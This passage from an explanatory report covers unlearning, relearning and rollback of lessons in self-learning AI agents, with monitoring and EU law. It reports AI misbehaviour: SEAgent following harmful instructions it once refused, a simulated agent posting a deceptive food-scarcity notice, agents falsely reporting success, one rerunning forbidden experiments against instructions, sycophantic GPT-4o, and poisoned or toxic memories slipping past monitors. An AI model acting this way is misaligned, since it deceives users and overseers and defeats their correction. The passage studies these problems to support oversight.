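| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| DurableUn-SAF | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Rounding can cancel a small change made by unlearning. If unlearning moves a number from 0.42 to 0.38, for example, both values round to 0.4. GradDiff seemed the most thorough unlearning method before rounding, but its rate of unwanted answers rose nineteenfold afterward. Khan and Sohel designed DurableUn-SAF so that its unlearning would survive rounding. It did, but the method also destroyed almost everything the model was supposed to keep.

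This weakness is not universal. Neither rounding to 8 bits nor compressing the model to 4 bits after merging the adapter into it restored the forgotten material. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose forgetting survives 4-bit rounding on collections of news articles and books. An operator can also test for the problem by checking the model in the form people will use.

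Further training is a bigger problem for an agent that keeps learning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of ten invented authors and then trained it on harmless data. In one test where gradient ascent was used to remove the names, training on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, restored none of the names, but training on similarly worded questions about different authors soon brought them back. A model trained to forget the names with SCRUB, another unlearning method, recovered them completely.

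An agent's work is full of text that follows the same pattern. If the clinic's model had unlearned one patient's preference for evening calls, training it on hundreds of notes about other patients' preferences might revive the first one. Yoon and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by paraphrasing the unwanted text in many ways before the model unlearned it.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports more reassuring results for harmless data. A few samples related to the forgotten subject fully restored what the models had unlearned, but unrelated samples did not. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different methods and the unrelated samples may also have differed in form from the forgotten text.

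Newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning is fragile when a method mainly changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, because further training easily restores them. Targeting the weaker patterns reduced recovery of the forgotten material. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than older ones, though not as well as full retraining. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that outscored seven others on one test of forgetting, but training the model on the forgotten material again still weakened its effect.

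Relearning alone doesn't prove that unlearning failed, since a model can also learn a fact that is new to it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the material to be kept, a comparison that applies the twin standard to weights. If the unlearned model learns the fact faster from the same amount of training, it probably still contained some trace of the fact.

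The same standard is needed when an operator removes data from both the memory store and the model's weights. Xu and colleagues describe a medical system that tried to remove 100 items from both. Afterwards the system retrieved none of the deleted memories, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about the items correctly. It may have known the answers from its general medical training, in which case a twin that never saw the items would have known them too.

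### When no single lesson is to blame

Unlearning requires a specific target, which some effects of training lack. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. They trained two models for 200 steps and measured every ten steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The rate declined gradually. Other models that had trained on their own material also became less safe, even when that material contained nothing openly harmful.

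SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen from its recent failures, changed more visibly. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

In the customer-service experiment with stored notes, safety held steady until it collapsed after one refund, so someone could have found and deleted the record of that refund. With Absolute-Zero, the decline happened over many steps, and nobody can identify a problem whose removal would restore the model's caution.

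Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the models with brief safety training. Its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. More training might have helped, but returning to an earlier checkpoint is more dependable, although the model would lose whatever coding skill it had gained since then.

### Passing experience to other agents

Agents can also pass on experience without training. They may share a memory store, publish skills for others to download, or write a note for whichever agent continues their work. A shared store is the easiest to correct, because the operator can delete an entry once and no agent will load it again. Deleting the entry does not remove any notes that agents have already made from it.

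*TerraLingua* (2026) shows how far experience can spread once it has left an agent's memory. Its simulated world started with twenty agents. Agents searched for food, sent messages, reproduced and died after at most 100 steps. Each agent's memory held only a few sentences, but agents could leave written notices on the ground for others to read, copy or change. The agent that wrote a notice chose how long it lasted, with no upper limit.

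One agent left a notice that food was scarce in the south. According to its recorded reasoning, it wanted to keep the others away and have the food to itself. Such a notice could easily remain after its author was gone. To withdraw it, someone would have to destroy the notice, then find every later notice that repeated the warning and every agent still acting on it.

Tracing those later notices would be hard even in a simulation that records everything. The researchers had a Claude model infer which earlier notices each one derived from, based on what its author had seen, remembered and thought, and kept only the links the model was fairly confident about. Companies whose agents exchange skills would rarely have such complete logs, and tests of MemoRepair showed that even a few missing links can hide many affected items.

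A search for the agents who read a notice could start in the community it came from. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a community read a notice from that community, compared with 6.0% of the agents outside it. Some of this difference comes from the definition of a community, because the researchers identified communities partly by who exchanged notices with whom. A search confined to the author's own community would also miss the readers outside it.

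The notices accumulated and agents built on them, but the experiment is weak evidence of improvement, Mesoudi and Thornton's third criterion. In the main version, the longest lines of descent averaged 175 steps, which resembles a cultural ratchet, but the researchers' scoring model rated most notices as containing nothing new and only about 0.4% as moderately or highly original. The agents didn't become better at surviving either. Populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps when agents could read the notices and 2,251 when they couldn't, perhaps because agents without access had less text to process.

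Published skills can spread hidden faults. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool for removing personal details from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool removed only a fixed list of details, so it left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. If the agent had published the tool, other agents could have made the same mistake without knowing the tool's history.

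Agents that receive such code may not notice its flaws. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in ordinary software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time. Telling it to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Recalling a published skill becomes harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose each owner of a copy has a 95% chance of deleting it when asked. With 20 owners, the chance that every copy is deleted is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 50 owners, it is about 8%. Xu and colleagues point out that a message confirming deletion doesn't prove the copy was deleted, and that a copy that was offline during the recall can restore the item when it reconnects.

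### What gets lost in a handover

Useful content often disappears by accident, even though unwanted content can be hard to take back. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured this loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each and left their successors a note of at most 300 characters. The games' designer could state all the rules within that limit, and agents given the designer's notes scored at least 4.6 out of 5.

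All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent, and the chain failed to pass on 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could instead read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the games where it was greatest. For a weaker model, they recovered 40%. Changing the agent did not cause the loss, since a newcomer with the full record generally did as well as the agent that had played the games.

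Many of the rules became clear only after several games. An agent might see a lamp blink and not mention it because the blink seemed unimportant. A later agent that sees the same lamp in another setting then has nothing to compare it with. This is slippage in Tomasello's sense, although the chain kept improving. In a similar experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of human players did about as well as individuals with unlimited attempts. But those players could pass on a route through a fixed game, whereas Liu changed the starting position every time.

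Mistakes disappeared faster than correct statements. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct statement was still correct in the next note 89% of the time. A wrong statement reappeared 60% of the time, and the next writer corrected it only 16% of the time. If these rates stayed constant, about 56% of correct statements would last through five handovers, compared with 8% of wrong ones. An operator who wants to remove a particular item can't rely on it disappearing this way, because it may be one of the 8%, or another agent may have copied it first.

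Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This should also make it easier to withdraw an item, because if an operator deletes it from the record, the next writer won't see it, as long as the writer doesn't also get the old summary.

Passing experience between agents is the closest to Tomasello's ratchet of the ways in which experience leaves a memory store. One agent learns something, others adopt it, and their successors can improve on it after the first agent has gone. POLIS also has this feature, because each model learns from answers that other models wrote and approved, and its evidence of improvement is better than TerraLingua's. Shared experience can still be given up, as human culture can. Someone who controlled every store and knew where all the copies were could delete them.

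### Effects in the outside world

An agent also leaves traces of its experience in what it does. It may change a database, add code to a shared project or send a letter. To undo an action is to return the world to the state it was in before. If $s$ is that state and $a$ is the action, an operation $u$ undoes it when

$$u(a(s)) = s$$

Compensation is a weaker remedy. It leaves the world in a different state but makes up for the harm, for example by refunding a customer or correcting a false statement.

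Suppose an agent lowers a price in a shop's database from €10 to €8 because of a false lesson about a sale. If the owner notices before anyone has seen the price, changing it back undoes the action completely. If 40 customers have already ordered at €8, restoring the price leaves their orders in place. The owner can accept the loss of €80 or cancel the orders and apologise, but either way the customers have been affected. The database operation is the same in both cases, so whether it fully undoes the action depends on what other people did before the price was restored.

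Similarly, when programmers merge an agent's change into a project, their version-control software can usually reverse it with a second change. But by then customers may have installed the faulty version, and other programmers may have written code that relies on it. The programmers still know how to reverse the change, but doing so takes more effort as more work depends on it. This is the economists' ratchet, and it can arise even when nobody wants to keep the agent's code. *TerraLingua* makes the related point that notices adopted by many agents steer what later agents write.

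A sent message is harder still to take back, because the recipient may have read it. In the clinic example, the insurer could delete the letter that mentions the patient's factory, but an employee who has read it may remember it. Xu and colleagues note that compensation can correct records without undoing a disclosure. Even if the clinic apologised, paid damages or persuaded the insurer not to use the information, the insurer would still have learned where the patient works.

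These outside effects come closest to being irreversible in practice, and disclosure is the clearest case. Even if an operator restores the agent's memory and weights perfectly, other people still know what they learned from it. There is less experimental evidence on these effects than on the other ways experience spreads. The ToolDelete tests, for instance, measured whether a model could still use a tool, but did not look for files or messages it had already produced with that tool. Xu and colleagues found no study that tested plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together.

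Text that an agent publishes can also end up in the weights of other companies' models. If the bakery's agent posts the wrong opening hours on a website, a developer may collect the page as training data. The bakery can correct the page, but it can't return another company's model to an earlier checkpoint. It would have to ask the developer to make the model unlearn the mistake, and it could do little to check the result.

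Publishing a model's weights creates the same problem for its developer. Khan and Sohel describe a user who downloads a model after the developer has made it unlearn someone's data, compresses it to 4 bits and recovers some of that data. Other users may still have the version from before the unlearning.

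## Checking lessons, detecting bad ones and deciding to revert

Some effects of a bad lesson are permanent, so the best time to deal with one is before the agent stores it. After that, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, decide how much to undo, and check later that the problem hasn't come back.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose trying to refute a lesson before storing it. Their system writes each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do, what result to expect, and an automatic way to check that result. In one example, a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives both dates. The lesson is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching, and software can check the result in the booking site's database.

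The system then adds the lesson temporarily and tests the agent on 40 tasks. The lesson should help with eight of them. Another 16 are likely to expose its faults, for instance because they look like the original task but need different behaviour. The last 16 are tasks that the agent could already do. For each task $x$, the system measures how much the lesson $h$ changes the agent's average score $J$:

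$$\Delta_h(x) = J(\Theta \oplus h, x) - J(\Theta, x)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the agent as it stands and $\Theta \oplus h$ is the same agent with the lesson added. The system stores the lesson only if it meets three conditions:

$$\hat G \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$$

$\hat G$ is the average gain on the first eight tasks. $\hat P_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of refutation tests in which the lesson lowers the score or doesn't produce the expected result, and $\hat D_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on familiar tasks. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so at these settings a single failed refutation test is enough to reject a lesson. If a narrower condition would separate the failures from the successes, the system can narrow the lesson once and test it again.

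In one run, the system considered 380 lessons and accepted 104. It rejected another 101 even though they had raised scores by enough to qualify. On average, those 101 lessons failed 22.8% of the refutation tests and lowered scores on familiar tasks by 4.9 points. A rule that kept every lesson with a large enough gain would have stored all 205, about half of which would have caused problems on other tasks.

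A better score is a poor reason to keep a lesson. The score usually comes from tasks like the one that produced the lesson, so it can't show what happens when the agent applies the lesson too widely. When the researchers removed the refutation tests, the share of stored lessons that later did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, while success on WebArena fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%. Someone who followed only the success rate could easily have missed the increase in harmful lessons.

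The method depends on automatic checks. When a language model judged the results instead, 9.4% of stored lessons did harm, almost as many as without refutation tests. This makes the method less useful for an agent like the bakery's, because the owner could hardly produce 40 checkable tasks about Monday opening hours.

For a simple fact, comparing the note with its source is more practical, and *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a system that does this. Ratings of usefulness can't replace the comparison, because a wrong graduation year is as relevant, new and recent as the right one. Such a check would probably have caught the bakery's misread email, unless the checking model misread it too.

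Comparing a new entry with the rest of the store is riskier. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that admitted only entries that agreed with the majority. Once most entries were false, the rule let in more false ones and kept out the corrections, until 99.3% of the store was false.

### Watching what the agent does

A lesson can pass every test and still become outdated. In *Experience Rot*, agents repeated their old commands after tools changed, even when the tool's description showed the new ones, and then reported success. The notes had been correct when the agents wrote them, so neither the notes nor the agents' reports would have alerted an overseer.

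Reading the store is also unreliable for predicting behaviour for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that agents ignore many of their lessons, so an alarming note may have no effect. Notes that look harmless may also change behaviour a great deal. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, compared matched conversations with toxic and neutral origins. Summaries of the toxic conversations scored low enough to pass a monitor, but agents that used them still produced more toxic text than agents with neutral summaries. Removing toxic material before summarising helped substantially, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave the material's influence in place.

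An overseer may also not know which notes are false. One agent in *Is this machine playing?* had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The note looked much like the agent's correct notes about the simulated world, but the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased that note. An overseer also can't find a missing lesson by reading the existing notes. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms and didn't climb one in 30 hours.

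Overseers therefore need to test agents' behaviour. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran the same request with and without memory. They attributed a violation to the memory if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. In their tests of personal agents, they put unique fake passwords in files and searched for them in the agents' replies, the files the agents wrote and the logs of their tool use. An agent may leave a password out of its reply but still copy it into a log.

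Saved snapshots let operators repeat such tests on earlier versions. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an experiment that gave every snapshot of an agent the same 80 tasks. One snapshot solved only six, mainly because of a fault in the surrounding software, though the result looked like drastic forgetting. After the repair, the final version solved 38 more tasks and lost only one. An operator who had blamed the agent's lessons might have deleted good ones.

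Snapshots can also show when a problem began. If an agent behaved well at the start and badly after task 400, an overseer can test the snapshot from task 200, then the one from task 100 or 300, and so on. Each test halves the range, so nine tests are enough to find the first bad snapshot among 400. This works only if the bad behaviour persists once it appears, and each snapshot may need several runs because the model's answers vary.

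Tang and colleagues' system keeps a separate running score of how often each stored lesson fails to have its expected effect, and stops loading any lesson whose score gets too high. Without this monitoring, the rate of violations after storage rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

Early detection matters because bad lessons get harder to reverse over time. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker's note can sit unused for months before a task activates it. A mistaken note can do the same. Meanwhile, the agent may write new lessons based on the bad note. *MemAudit* (2026) warns that once bad entries reinforce one another, they become harder to isolate and remove one at a time.

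Chen and colleagues measured the effect of timing in a store that only grows. It started with ten entries, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight entries at random, answered a question and added its answer to the store. The researchers also arranged for a fixed number of the added entries to be correct:

| When the correct entries arrived | Runs that ended with a mostly false store |
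|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Adding $R$ correct entries to a store of $n$ multiplies the false share by

$$\frac{n}{n+R}$$

Adding ten correct entries to a store of ten halves the share that is false, but adding them to a store of 150 reduces it by only a sixteenth. Early corrections also change what the agent reads, and so what it writes next. The test's exact figures wouldn't carry over to a real agent, because the facts were invented and the software chose entries at random. When it chose them by similarity, the share of stores that ended up mostly false changed by 50 percentage points in one condition.

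### A bad lesson at task 120

In a hypothetical case, an agent handles returns for an online shoe shop. In task 120, it refunds a customer for split soles without asking for a photograph, because the maker has recalled that model. It then saves a lesson that customers with faulty shoes don't need to send a photograph. After task 400, the shop's accountant notices that refunds have doubled.

By then the agent has written another 139 lessons. Of these, 115 have nothing to do with the mistake. The other 24 derive from it, nine of them entirely and 15 with some other support. The shop has four main options:

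| Option | Other lessons lost | Tasks to rerun | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot from before task 120 | 139 | 0 | The snapshot exists and contains no earlier mistake |
| Replay from task 120 | None directly, but some may come out differently | 281 | The recorded messages still fit what the agent does |
| Withdraw the lesson and everything derived from it | 9, plus 15 until the software rebuilds them | 0 | The provenance records are complete |
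| Add a correction | 0 | 0 | The agent finds the correction and follows it |

Restoring the snapshot works even if nobody knows which lessons the mistake affected, but the shop would lose 115 good lessons and the agent's notes on refunds it has already paid.

Replay should preserve more, but the recorded messages wouldn't fit the tasks that matter. In those tasks, the corrected agent would ask customers for photographs, and the shop would have to invent their replies or leave the tasks out.

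Withdrawing only the derived items keeps the 115 unrelated lessons, but the shop may believe it has finished when it hasn't. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers measure how complete a rollback is by counting only the derived items they have discovered. If the shop's records lead it to 18 of the 24 derived items and it repairs all 18, it can report complete success while the other six remain in use.

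Adding a correction is the easiest option, but an agent may not follow it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that ran machine-learning experiments. They had instructions not to retest training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, because it caused overfitting. One system tested it at least six times anyway, reasoning that the circumstances were different this time. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports better results for a system that repairs an agent's mistakes and saves the lesson. When the agent met a task again, 76.9% of its repairs still worked, compared with 52.4% without the system. On the third encounter, 67.3% worked, compared with 42.9%, so about a third failed even with the system.

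If the shop has good provenance records, it should withdraw the bad lesson and the 24 derived from it, rebuild what it can, and add a note that only the recalled model is exempt from the photograph rule. Without such records, it could restore the snapshot and run admission tests on the 139 later lessons before returning any to the store. Either way, it should keep a copy of the store as it was after task 400, in case the repair goes wrong. It will have to deal separately with the refunds it has already paid.

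### Whether the lesson comes back

A repair that works once may not last. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. They told each repair method which memories were faulty, checked whether the agent then gave the right answer, and ran the last request again on a fresh agent with the repaired store. Multiplying the share of successful repairs by the share that survived the second run gives the share that lasted:

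| Method | Right answer after repair | Failure returned | Repair lasted | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Let a model choose what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Replay only the affected steps that led to the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Replay nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

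Selective replay gave the most right answers at first. Broad replay produced the most lasting repairs but needed about four times as many model calls. Selective replay did worst with outdated memories, where the failure returned in 78.1% of the repaired cases. An operator who checked only the first answer would have chosen selective replay, the worse method for a lasting repair. The results come from a single run with GPT-4o, and real operators would first have to find the faulty memories themselves.

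The experiment repeated only one request, so it couldn't show whether an agent would learn the same bad lesson again from new work. The shoe shop's agent may well do so, because its weights haven't changed and it still sees the recall notice and customers who are pleased to get quick refunds. A lesson that the model can easily work out from its surroundings resembles the behaviours that individuals can reinvent after a tradition has died out, which Tennie, Call and Tomasello place in the "zone of latent solutions".

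A behaviour can return after an agent's note about it is forgotten, because agents can discover it again. In *Is this machine playing?*, almost all of the 13 agents discovered the rock-throwing technique for making extra blocks, although they had started with the same empty notes and no person or other agent had told them about it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) claims that a forgotten agent memory can't re-emerge unless a person deliberately reintroduces it, which may be true of the exact note.

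The same experiment suggests how misleading an early check could be. The world began with enough blocks for two towers. When the researchers gave 13 new agents an hour to build as many as possible, only two built more than two. If an agent had a 15% chance of finding the technique in each hour, its chance of finding it within 30 hours would be

$$1 - 0.85^{30} \approx 0.99$$

This is a rough estimate, because the agents had a set goal in the one-hour test and none in the 30-hour runs. But it shows how an agent could go an hour without a deleted technique and still relearn it by the next day. Each test of an agent with edited notes lasted only an hour, so the researchers didn't measure relearning over a longer period. False beliefs varied more from agent to agent than the rock technique did, which suggests an arbitrary mistake is less likely to return unless something in the environment encourages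 it.

Some researchers have begun to include recurrence in their definitions of success. Xu and colleagues require

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p$$

where $V$ is the influence that remains and $\epsilon_p$ is the most the overseer will accept. The condition must hold for every path $p$ by which the item could affect the agent, every kind of access or attack $a$, and every chosen time $h$ after the removal. They found too little evidence to establish that removals hold up when a system goes on changing.

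*memorywire* (2026) describes a test that scores recovery from 30 planted entries. It combines the share of bad entries removed with the share of useful memory kept, then multiplies the result by a measure of how well the bad entries are kept from returning. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of seven methods, while a set of detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036. But these entries were planted, and deleting by source wouldn't have caught the shoe shop's lesson, which the agent wrote itself after a legitimate refund.

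To test a rollback directly, researchers could delete a lesson, let the agent work in the same environment for a few hundred more tasks, and count how often the lesson returned. The agent's twin, which was never exposed to the lesson, should do the same tasks. If the twin learns the lesson just as often, the rollback was complete and the environment is the problem. For the shop, the remedy would be to add a refutation test that uses a claim for shoes the maker hasn't recalled. The next time the agent proposes the lesson, the test should reject it.

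### When people depend on what the agent has learned

Operators sometimes decide against reversing a change, even when it would be easy, because people have come to rely on it, as in the economists' ratchet. The shoe shop's customers may now expect instant refunds, and its staff may have stopped checking photographs. Two decisions OpenAI faced about GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, show how much such dependence can matter, though both were about the model itself, not about restoring a memory store.

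On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the formal tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. OpenAI added that in some cases a user's saved memories made the sycophancy worse.

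In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users objected, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to OpenAI's retirement notice of January 2026, some of them had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

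People had used the April update for three days when it was reversed, and the reversal returned them to a model they knew. GPT-4o's first withdrawal, in August, took away a model they had been using for more than a year. Restoring an old memory store could feel more like the August change to someone who has spent months teaching an agent how they work. Users would find the decision easier to accept if they could see which lessons they would lose and why. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that people need this kind of information, including where an item came from and what derives from it, to challenge a decision about it.

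### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. An agent that screens job applicants and uses its past decisions as examples would be an obvious case. The rule doesn't mention memory stores, but the Act describes adaptiveness as an ability to change while in use, which fits an agent that learns from its notes even though its weights stay fixed.

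Article 14 requires that people be able to override or reverse a high-risk system's output and stop the system. Neither article explicitly requires the provider to be able to restore an earlier version of what the system has learned. A system that changes substantially needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

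As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk systems built into products, Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028. The bakery's ordering agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

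The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people require a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances, and Xu and colleagues note that copies in memories, caches and tool records make this harder. The AI Act's rules will partly work against erasure, because providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help an operator trace a bad lesson to the task that produced it, but if the lesson goes unnoticed for longer than that, the record of the task may already be gone.
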